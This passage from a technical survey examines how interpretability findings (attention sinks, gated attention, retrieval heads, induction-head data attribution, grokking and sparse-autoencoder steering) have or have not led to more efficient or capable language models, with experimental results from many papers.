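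Xiao and his colleagues compared Miller's fixed version with a trainable sink token at the start of every text, using models with 160 million parameters. With one early token and 1,023 recent ones in the cache, perplexity was 18.49 for a standard model, 19.90 with Miller's version and 18.01 with the trainable token. The standard model reached 18.05 when it kept two early tokens, so the trainable token improved quality only slightly.

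OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models in which training sets a separate *s* for each head. This adds only 2,304 parameters to the larger model, which has 117 billion. Half of the layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens, so in longer texts they can no longer attend to the first token, and the built-in sink replaces it. MIT HAN Lab reads the model card as attributing the design to StreamingLLM, but the card calls the term "similar to" both Miller's proposal and attention sinks. Its description of the architecture includes no measurement of the term's effect.

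The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares versions of a model with 32 billion parameters, each trained on 250 billion tokens. With full attention in every layer, the model scored 57.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Limiting most layers to a window of 128 tokens lowered the score to 54.9%, and adding OpenAI's sink term raised it to 58.3%. After further training on long texts, the version with the window and sink term equalled or beat full attention on four long-text tests.

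Xiaomi then used the design in a model with 309 billion parameters, where 39 of the 48 layers have short windows. This reduces the cache for long texts nearly sixfold. The saving comes from the short windows, which are an old idea, but the sink term made it possible to use very short ones without losing quality. Xiaomi adopted the term because it worked and notes that the theory behind sinks is still unsettled.

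OpenAI's version may not do everything the first token did, because a sink without a value vector lets a head output almost nothing but cannot supply a useful constant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) therefore suggests that the gpt-oss models still rely on massive activations at the first token.

### Gated attention

Another approach is to reduce a head's output after the head has gathered its values. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. The team, most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared more than 30 variants. The table gives results for models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens.

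| Version | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Attention on first token (%) | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard attention | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7 | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8 | 94 |
| One gate for each head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3 | 98 |
| Gate on the values instead | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7 | 125 |
| Output gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1 | 892 |

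The best gate lowered perplexity by 0.265. Using one gate per head achieved most of that gain with 1.6 million extra parameters, while adding 400 million parameters as extra MLPs lowered perplexity by only 0.062. The gates slowed the models by less than 2%.

The gates also made training more stable. In a run of 3.5 trillion tokens with a smaller model, they removed nearly all the sudden jumps in training loss. In another test, the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.0053 to 0.008. The standard model's training broke down, while the gated model's perplexity improved slightly, from 7.10 to 7.08. Qiu and his colleagues suggest that massive activations cause rounding errors in low-precision training arithmetic, and that the gates help by shrinking these activations.

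The gated model's advantage over the standard model was largest after both were adapted to texts much longer than those in training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text test and the standard model 31.7. Before this adaptation, their scores at 32,000 tokens, the length both had trained on, were almost equal, at 79.8 and 79.5.

The table does not show that removing attention sinks caused the improvement in perplexity. A gate on the values produced more than three quarters of the improvement while the first token still got 30% of the attention. A gate that could not close produced nearly half of it with the sink almost intact. Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that a gate lets the head compute more. In standard attention, one matrix produces the values and a second processes the head's output. With nothing nonlinear between them, the two are equivalent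 to a single, more limited matrix. The gate adds a nonlinear step between them.

In this case, the explanation mostly came after the design. The researchers had noticed that a more complicated design kept its advantage when they stripped it down to little more than a gate. They then tested variants and analysed the best one. But they also cite a 2023 study that had added gates to attention to help heads do nothing, in order to make BERT and image models easier to quantize. Understanding idle heads had therefore already led someone to use a gate, though for a different purpose.

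The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the gate. In the later Qwen3.5-397B, 15 of the 60 layers use gated attention and the other 45 use a recurrent alternative, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI.

Gates and learned sinks are more closely related than they look. If the model computes a number *z* from the current token and the gate is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then

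σ(z) × (Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) vⱼ) / Z = (Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) vⱼ) / (Z + e⁻ᶻ Z)

where vⱼ is a token's value and *Z* is the usual denominator of softmax. The gate therefore does the same as a sink whose size changes with the current token. If *z* is −3, about 95% of the attention goes nowhere. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes another large open model, uses this equivalence to explain its own gates and reports that they consistently did better than fixed sinks.

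*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that eliminating sinks made performance worse, while weakening them moderately improved it. This need not contradict the results from Qwen, because a gate lets each head add little or nothing to the output without needing a sink.

### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the heads that look up information, whereas attention sinks concern heads that have nothing to look up. The researchers hid a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. One such sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

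They scored each head by how often it copied tokens from the hidden sentence. A head got credit for a token in that sentence if it attended most strongly to it as the model wrote the same token. A head that did this for nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scored 0.9. Over about 600 tests per model, 3 to 6% of heads averaged more than 0.1, and the researchers called these retrieval heads. Between 45 and 73% of heads scored zero.

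Disabling about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the test below 50 out of 100. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but made up an answer. When an intact model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink.

This study is a clear case of mechanistic interpretability because the researchers tested heads by disabling them. They name induction heads and a copying mechanism from 2016 as important inspirations, and they had practical uses in mind from the start. In Llama-2-7B, a cache for 100,000 tokens takes more than 50 gigabytes, so one chip can serve perhaps a fiftieth as many users as it could with texts of 2,000 tokens. Since about 95% of heads do not retrieve, the researchers suggested that developers might discard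 most of what those heads store.

### DuoAttention

Six months later, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) carried out this suggestion in *DuoAttention*, which combines the findings on retrieval heads and attention sinks. Retrieval heads keep the keys and values of the whole text, while the other heads, which the team calls streaming heads, keep only those of the sinks and the most recent tokens. Two team members had worked on the retrieval-head study, and one of them had also led the work on attention sinks.

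To sort the heads, the researchers gave each key-value head a trainable number α between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of its output:

output = α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (sinks and recent tokens only)

The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the α values, using long texts that contained ten hidden passwords. One part of the loss penalised changes in the model's internal activity while it recalled the passwords, and the other penalised large values of α, so a head kept a high α only if restricting its attention harmed recall. Training took a few hours on eight chips. The researchers then let the heads with the highest values use full attention.

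| Model | Heads with full attention | Memory reduction | Speed of generating text | Speed of reading the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | up to 2.55 times | up to 2.18 times | up to 1.73 times |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | up to 1.67 times | up to 1.50 times | up to 1.63 times |

Accuracy fell only slightly. With half the usual cache, Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% on MMLU, down from 79.38%, and 47.1% on a programming test, down from 47.9%. H2O, an earlier method that keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, scored 32.1% on the programming test with the same amount of memory. The researchers also fitted 3.3 million tokens on a single chip, 6.4 times as many as usual, but most of that gain came from quantization.

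DuoAttention needed full attention in a far larger share of heads than the 5% that Wu and his colleagues had identified. Its definition is broader and includes heads that matter for long texts but don't copy anything word for word. In Llama-3-8B, each key-value head also serves four query heads, so it has to keep the whole text if any of the four needs it.

The researchers used the interpretability finding that a minority of heads handles long-range context to guide their design, but they identified those heads through ordinary optimisation rather than the original method. When they sorted heads by their attention patterns instead, recall was significantly worse.

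Others were already working on similar ideas. In 2019, researchers identified heads in translation models that attended to words based on position, grammar or rarity, and found that they could remove most of the other heads with little loss in translation quality. In 2023, a system called FastGen gave heads different caches depending on whether they attended to nearby tokens, punctuation or the whole text. RazorAttention, which appeared in the same year as DuoAttention, also separated retrieval heads from the rest. Without the study of retrieval heads, developers would probably have developed a similar method within a year or so.

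### Compression and hybrid designs in 2026

The clearest case of interpretability guiding a more efficient model comes from Alibaba. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace most full attention with linear attention, which uses a fixed amount of memory. Developers usually combine the two by giving each layer one kind or the other. The researchers found that neighbouring layers behave much alike, which makes it hard to choose which ones should keep full attention, but that heads within a layer differ sharply.

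They chose the heads by activation patching, a standard method in interpretability. Suppose a text contains the password 7481 and an altered copy contains 2960. The researchers run the model on the first text but replace one head's output with its output on the second. They then measure

m = (score of the right answer) − (score of the altered answer)

If replacing the head's output reduces *m* from 6 to 2, the model relies on that head to find the password. If *m* falls only to 5.9, the head probably doesn't need full attention. Selecting heads this way takes only a few runs on a small set of texts.

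Tan and his colleagues converted a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters in this way, using 15 billion tokens of further training. With seven parts linear attention to one part full attention, it performed as well on long texts as a model that mixed the two by layer at three to one, so it needed about half as much full attention. At 512,000 tokens, its retrieval score was more than 69% higher than the original model's, though the original was designed for much shorter texts. Nobody has yet reported the same result for a large commercial model.

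Hobbhahn and Chan worried about this kind of use. Tan and colleagues are engineers at a company that competes to build strong models, and they used interpretability methods to decide which parts of a network to keep. They cite Anthropic's mathematical framework for transformer circuits as part of the basis for their analysis.

Other recent methods give every head its own memory budget instead of sorting heads into two groups. HeadKV sets the budgets in advance from examples that require both retrieval and reasoning. *SGD-KV* (2026) sets them by how much each head contributes to summarising, and gives more memory to early layers. According to the paper, HeadKV may discard passages that matter for an answer but share no obvious words with the question. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out a similar weakness in the original definition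 of retrieval heads, which scores heads on exact copying and so can miss those that find a passage the model then paraphrases.

Some newer methods work without identifying each head's role. *ChampionKV* (2026) cites induction heads and retrieval heads as evidence that heads differ, but sets each head's budget by how concentrated its attention is on the current text. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) stores the keys and values of some heads and uses them to estimate those of the other heads. By February 2026, treating heads differently was so familiar that *CompilerKV* (2026), which names DuoAttention as its closest predecessor, did not present the idea as new.

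Reported savings can be much larger than DuoAttention's. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) notes that many methods shrink the cache by 70 to 90% on standard benchmarks. It warns that these benchmarks mostly measure overall accuracy, which may not show whether the model can still use the tokens left in the cache.

Compression also has a more basic limit, which *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) shows mathematically. Once attention can pick out individual tokens, how far a developer can compress the cache depends on what the developer knows about later questions. Someone who gives a chatbot a long contract might ask about any clause in it. A developer who knows which heads retrieve information still doesn't know which clause those heads will have to find. DuoAttention avoids this problem by keeping the whole text for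 those heads, so it saves less memory.

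## What studies of training dynamics offer to those who train models

Researchers can also watch circuits form by saving copies of a model at intervals during training and examining each one. A developer who knew which data make a useful circuit form might train a model with less compute, change the data once the circuit has formed, or stop a run that is damaging the circuit. Training loss is a limited guide to these changes because it averages over every token, so a model can gain or lose a skill while the loss barely moves.

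### Repeated data and damaged circuits

Large text collections contain many duplicated passages, and developers sometimes repeat good sources on purpose. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured the effect of this repetition in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, training models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens appeared once and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times.

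The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was a sample of 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, after which the model predicted new text about as well as a normally trained model half its size. Rough arithmetic suggests why. A model of this size has a loss of about 2.0, a model half as large has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. If memorising the repeated 10% uses up half the model's capacity, the average training loss is

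0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorising even though the model gets worse at everything else. The sample is too large to memorise with far fewer repeats, and small enough to memorise with little capacity when there are far more.

Repeated data harmed copying most. When repeats made up 3% of the training tokens, they reduced a model's effective size by at most 13% on ordinary text, but by up to two thirds on a test that repeated a paragraph of Harry Potter 11 times. At the second appearance of "Dursley", a two-layer model trained on unique text gave the last piece of the name a probability of 92%, while one trained with repeats gave it 10%. Induction heads also became worse at finding the matching earlier token. The paper gives this loss as a factor of about 1.5 in effective size in one passage and 2 in another.

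Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising displaces the circuits that generalise. Their evidence is that the two kinds of damage occurred together. They examined a two-layer model to see whether its induction head had become less active or other heads were interfering with it, and found no clear sign of either.

The practical lesson, to remove duplicates, was already known. Hernandez and colleagues cite a 2021 study showing that duplicated text harms language models, and experiments with Gopher, a DeepMind model, in which removing exact and near duplicates helped. Interpretability research later provided a possible explanation. The paper also reports that the damage peaks when the loss on the repeated sample approaches zero, which developers can use as a warning sign without knowing anything about circuits. The copying test also showed more damage than the measurement of the attention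 heads, so a developer who wants to catch this fault would do better to test copying directly.

Some repetition is harmless. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over a dataset do almost no harm. Hernandez and colleagues, however, extrapolated from their results and predicted that repeating data only twice could noticeably harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, if it trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The two results concern different situations, since one involves repeating everything four times and the other a small sample 100 times.

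### Grokking and the modular-addition circuit

A network sometimes memorises its training examples quickly, fails on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly learns to handle those too. Researchers call this grokking. It interests developers because a run that looks stuck may be about to succeed.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied the best-understood case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but did badly on the rest until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times.

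By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm. The network turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds numbers by adding angles. A full turn brings it back to the start, which takes care of the remainder. It does this at five different speeds of rotation and gives each possible answer *c* a score of approximately

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

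where the αₖ are positive weights. For 100 + 20, the answer 7 makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine is 1 and the total is 5 if all the weights are 1. For the answer 8, the five cosines add up to about −2. Using several speeds makes even neighbouring answers easy to tell apart. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its loss rose sharply. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%.

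They could then track the circuit through training. One of their measures, excluded loss, is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit grew steadily while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking a network's weights, removed the remaining memorised answers.

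A developer with this measure would have known at pass 5,000 that the run was worth continuing. But the researchers could only identify the five frequencies to remove by studying the finished network. Barez and colleagues write that researchers usually derive such measures from a fully trained model and then apply them to copies saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures work only for this task, took a lot of manual work to find, and cannot predict when the jump will come.

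It is also unclear how much grokking matters for language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappeared when they gave their network enough data. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues separated grammar questions whose key phrase had appeared in a stretch of the training text from those whose phrase had not, and observed delayed generalisation in five areas of grammar.

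### Attempts to speed up grokking

If the useful solution arrives late, a developer would like to bring it forward. At each training step, the training process computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treated the sequence of gradients as a signal, like sound, with fast and slow components. They guessed that the fast component leads to memorising and the slow one to generalising, so they amplified the slow one:

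new gradient = gradient + λ × (average of recent gradients)

On multiplication modulo 97, a small transformer normally needed 39,890 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new examples. With this change and some weight decay, it needed about 790, roughly a fiftieth as many. The method also shortened the delay in recognising handwritten digits by a factor of 22.

The size of these gains depends on how slow the original runs were. Networks learning ordinary tasks such as digit recognition grok only after special treatment, which for a film-review task was starting with unusually large weights. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights, so a developer could often avoid the delay instead of shortening it. Lee and colleagues did not test a large language model. They cite the modular-addition study, but their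 method comes from signal processing and does not use the circuit.

Later work has not made Grokfast a general tool. *NeuralGrok* (2025) replaces Grokfast's fixed formula with a small network that learns how to transform the gradients. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) combines Grokfast with a method that speeds up grokking by shaping a network's internal representations. At Grokfast's standard strength, all ten runs stalled. At a weaker setting, five of the ten succeeded, but no faster than without Grokfast.

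The closest attempt to apply the idea to language models is *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) at Renmin University and Tencent. They trained models with 162 million parameters and tested whether the models, after reading 50 random sequences, could complete one of them when shown its beginning again. Training loss had levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy didn't jump until about 15 billion. Nanda and colleagues had found that grokking needs weight decay or another form of regularization, so Lv and colleagues tried weight decay and attention dropout, which randomly disables part of the attention during training. Dropout brought the jump forward to 10 billion tokens, and both methods raised the final copying accuracy.

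An interpretability finding guided this experiment, but it led to two techniques that developers already used. Lv and colleagues lacked the computing power to train models good enough for few-shot tests, so they showed only that copying improved. They also found that the in-context learning score from Anthropic's induction-head study levelled off after about 1.85 billion tokens, so a developer watching that score would have missed the later jump in copying. None of these studies produced a large language model that trained faster or performed better overall.

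### Which data make induction heads form

Induction heads are a more promising target than grokking, because they form in ordinary language models and copying clearly lowers the loss. The training data influence when they form. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) cites earlier work that linked in-context learning to burstiness, the tendency of a word to appear several times in one text and not at all in most others. It also cites a finding that models learn in-context tasks sooner when trained on several at once. According to *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), induction heads may not form if the data allow an easier shortcut, and they can disappear later in training.

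To find the responsible texts, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight given to one training example would alter a model. They applied the method to a single attention head:

influence of text z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the text z, and ∇f is the gradient of a score for how well the head performs its function. Both gradients are taken with respect to that head's weights only. *H* describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the same weights. Roughly, a text has a large influence if training on it moves the head's weights in the direction that improves the head's score.

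The most influential texts were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX and XML files, computer code, database rows and meaningless strings such as the same four letters repeated. Chen and colleagues then retrained four models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, to check the estimates. Induction heads formed later or more weakly when they removed the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, and sooner when they duplicated those texts. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect.

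This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that repetition damages induction heads, because the two studies concern different kinds of repetition. A model can memorise a passage that recurs across the training set, so it does not need to copy it. But copying is the best way to predict a string that recurs within a single text the model has not seen before. A developer who removes duplicate documents therefore has no reason to remove documents that contain internal repetition, even if a quality filter would flag them as rubbish.

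The choice of texts affected when the induction heads developed much more than their final induction scores. Models trained with and without the influential texts eventually reached similar scores, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts during the critical period. Chen and colleagues concluded that almost any text contributes a little to the circuit and that repetitive text contributes more per token.

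It is less clear when to use such data during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found that training examples' effects on one another change as induction heads form, which suggests that the best data might change during a run. But Chen and colleagues found that influential texts identified at one stage of training also worked at others. *Patterning* (2026) proposes a more general method that calculates what change in the data should produce a desired internal structure. This calculation can be done once before training or repeatedly during it.

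### Training data designed to build the circuit

Chen and colleagues also used their finding to develop a method for generating training data, with interpretability guiding every step. They gave a language model the 2,000 most influential texts and had it describe the patterns, then write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16% in all four models at the end of the period they studied. Patterns from the smallest model worked better in the largest model than the largest model's own patterns, so a developer could use a small model to search for useful data with less compute.

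In the earlier retraining experiments, duplicating the influential texts had also improved the models' in-context learning scores, and removing them had worsened the scores. But the generated text did not improve the models' general capabilities. Their loss on ordinary text and their recall of facts closely followed those of models trained without the extra data. Chen and colleagues present this as reassurance that the data do no harm.

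Sabry and Belz ran a stricter test by giving every model the same compute. They mixed short artificial passages into ordinary text. Each passage consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, they inserted a passage before half of the ordinary texts on average, then steadily reduced this share to zero by the end. The table compares these models with models trained only on ordinary text. Its last two columns show how much few-shot scores on simple word and list tasks fell when the researchers disabled the strongest induction heads.

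| Parameters | Perplexity, natural text only | Perplexity, with copying passages | Fall without induction heads, natural text only | Fall without induction heads, with copying passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | 19.5% | 14.5% |

Training on the copying passages worsened perplexity at every model size, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. The passages made almost no difference on standard few-shot benchmarks. On the word and list tasks, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone. The two smaller models developed more induction heads when trained with the passages but depended on those heads less, as if the extra heads were redundant. The largest model showed broader induction activity when trained on natural text alone.

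Sabry and Belz conclude that a developer should check whether a model needs a circuit, not only whether it has one. However, they examined only finished models, so they could not tell whether the passages made the heads form sooner. Their contexts were also just 1,024 tokens long, and some of the harm may have come simply from replacing natural text.

### Warming up on artificial languages

Another approach, called pre-pretraining, trains a model on artificial sequences before natural text. These are often sequences of interleaved brackets, such as "( [ ) ]", in which the model has to track which brackets are still open. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) found that replacing some natural text with bracket sequences saved compute in its experiments, though too many made the model worse. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reported similar benefits from small amounts of abstract data in models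 with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 disagree about whether the benefit is real. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) supports it, based on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, a 500-step warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points. A warm-up of the same length on natural text raised it by only 0.2, so extra training steps do not explain the gain. In a longer run, the model with the bracket warm-up scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of ordinary training, while the model without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The warm-up used about 1 billion tokens, far fewer than the 21 billion it saved. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain fell to 0.6 points.

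Yamaguchi and colleagues found that warmed-up models were better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, but showed no consistent improvement in grammar, which researchers had thought training on brackets would prepare them for. The three artificial tasks that helped all require a model to find a specific earlier position. A fourth task, removing duplicates from a list, only requires remembering which items have appeared, and it lowered the average score by 7.2 points. The explanation that warm-up teaches models to find earlier positions resembles the research on induction heads, but it rests on test scores, not an examination of circuits. The technique also came before the explanation, since researchers were already training language models on music and artificial grammars in 2020.

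Stern and colleagues, by contrast, found that warming up on artificial data never beat using natural text throughout, when each method had the same total compute and was judged by its loss on natural text. This held even when they had only 100 million tokens of natural text and had to repeat it many times, and also for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. Benchmark scores showed no advantage either, apart from a few gains at small budgets.

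Stern and colleagues also found that some earlier successes probably came from the warm-up making up for a poor starting point. When they repeated a published experiment with a different kind of artificial data, the warm-up improved perplexity by 5.4%, as in the original. Changing the size of the random numbers from which the token vectors start improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer helped. They also saw models lose their skill at the artificial task as soon as training on natural text began. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve performance on natural text.

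The disagreement may partly reflect what each group measured, because a model can score higher on benchmarks without a lower average loss. Scale may also matter, since Yamaguchi and colleagues report their largest savings in a model more than three times the size of any that Stern and colleagues trained. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights, and better ones might shrink their gain as well. If the gain holds with better starting weights, it would be a substantial capabilities insight, saving about a quarter of the training tokens at 3 billion parameters.

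Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend that future warm-up tasks directly target long-range retrieval. Stern and colleagues tested one such task, in which the model looks up the value assigned to a name earlier in the sequence. When natural text was scarce, training on this task worked marginally better than training on the other artificial data, but worse than repeating the same natural text.

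## Changing a model's behaviour by steering its features

Developers can also change a trained model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering its internal activity while it runs. This is called steering. Once researchers find the direction in that activity that represents a concept, they can immediately strengthen or weaken the concept, so steering is the most direct way to use an interpretability finding to change behaviour. If researchers could find a direction for careful reasoning or for telling the truth, steering might make a model more capable.

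### How steering works

In the simplest method, a researcher picks a layer and changes the residual stream *h* at each token to

h′ = h + αw

where *w* is a direction of length one and α is the strength. The later layers then run as usual on the altered vector. A negative α suppresses the concept.

One way to find *w* is to collect texts that express the concept and texts that do not, record the model's average activity on each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Researchers call this the difference in means. For example, suppose a model's residual stream had only two numbers, and its average activity was (4, 5) on polite replies and (1, 1) on blunt ones. The difference would be (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, would give a *w* of (0.6, 0.8).

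Suppose the stream at some token is (2, 1). Its politeness, measured along *w*, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering with a strength of 5 moves the stream to (5, 5) and raises the measurement to 7, slightly above the average of 6.4 for polite replies. A strength of 50 would move it to (32, 41) and raise the measurement to 52. No vector like this occurred in the later layers' training, so there is no reason to expect a sensible answer.

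A sparse autoencoder supplies directions for concepts that nobody chose in advance, one for each feature. With these, researchers often clamp a feature to a chosen value *c* instead of adding a fixed amount. If the feature's current activation is *z*, the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out comes to

h′ = h + (c − z)w

Clamping politeness to 7 would add 5 units at a token where it is 2, but only one unit where it is already 6.

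### Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They then clamped individual features to multiples of their highest observed activation. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

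In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude steered this way for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. A post of the same title by the programmer Simon Willison quotes its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, which included an instruction to pour the chocolate over the bridge. The intervention, which Anthropic described as precise and surgical, changed only one feature but spoiled answers to questions unrelated to bridges.

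Other features in the same study were more closely related to useful skills. One responded to many kinds of programming error, including misspelt variable names and division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on a program with a misspelt variable, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the mistake. After a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the program correctly, though this depended on the prompt's exact details. Clamping a feature for addition made the model predict an output of 3 for a program that multiplied 1 by 2.

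These experiments are good evidence that the features do what their labels suggest. However, most of the changes made the model's answers wrong, and a programmer can ask the model to fix a bug without steering its features.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects of steering 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on accuracy on two tests of knowledge, MMLU and the medical test PubMedQA. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features.

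Even within the safe range, the effects were hard to predict. One feature responds to discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for concerns about immigration raised it by only 3.9%. The researchers had labelled features by the texts that activate them, and these labels do not show how a feature affects the output.

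One feature, for presenting multiple perspectives, worked better. At a strength of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17% without reducing accuracy on the bias test. But early tests suggested that carefully written prompts were about as well targeted as steering, and prompts don't require training an autoencoder. Anthropic had chosen the features for their connection to bias and was not searching for features that raise test scores.

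### Prompting and fine-tuning as competitors

Prompting a model and fine-tuning its weights on examples are both well-tested ways to change its behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with both. The group, mostly at Stanford, included Christopher Potts, who had argued that interpretability leads to better models.

They took 500 concepts from the published feature labels of a set of autoencoders and tried to make two of Google's Gemma 2 models work each concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

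score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A relevant and fluent answer that only partly includes the concept scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any of the three grades is 0, the score is 0, so a steered model scores 0 if it writes about bridges when someone asked for a recipe. The researchers picked the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The table averages their results over the two layers they tested in each model.

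| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained change to internal activity) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and produce the concept) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
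| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, while steering with difference in means or autoencoder features hardly improved. If that pattern continues, steering will fall further behind prompting as models get better at following instructions. With every steering method, stronger steering also made answers less relevant.

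*AxBench* introduced ReFT-r1, the best steering method in the table, which learns its direction from 144 labelled examples per concept. It works on a model's internal activity, but people can use it without understanding that activity. The same is true of LoReFT, which the researchers counted as fine-tuning. Methods that performed closer to prompting relied more on ordinary optimisation.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

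Autoencoders also did badly at detecting concepts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their labelled features scored 0.695 in *AxBench*, and difference in means scored 0.942. Wu, Arora and colleagues partly blame the automatically assigned labels, which often described single words instead of broader ideas.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task that matters for safety, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They tested their detectors on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training. They hoped that a detector built from a few autoencoder features would ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and so work better on new ones. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction from labelled examples.

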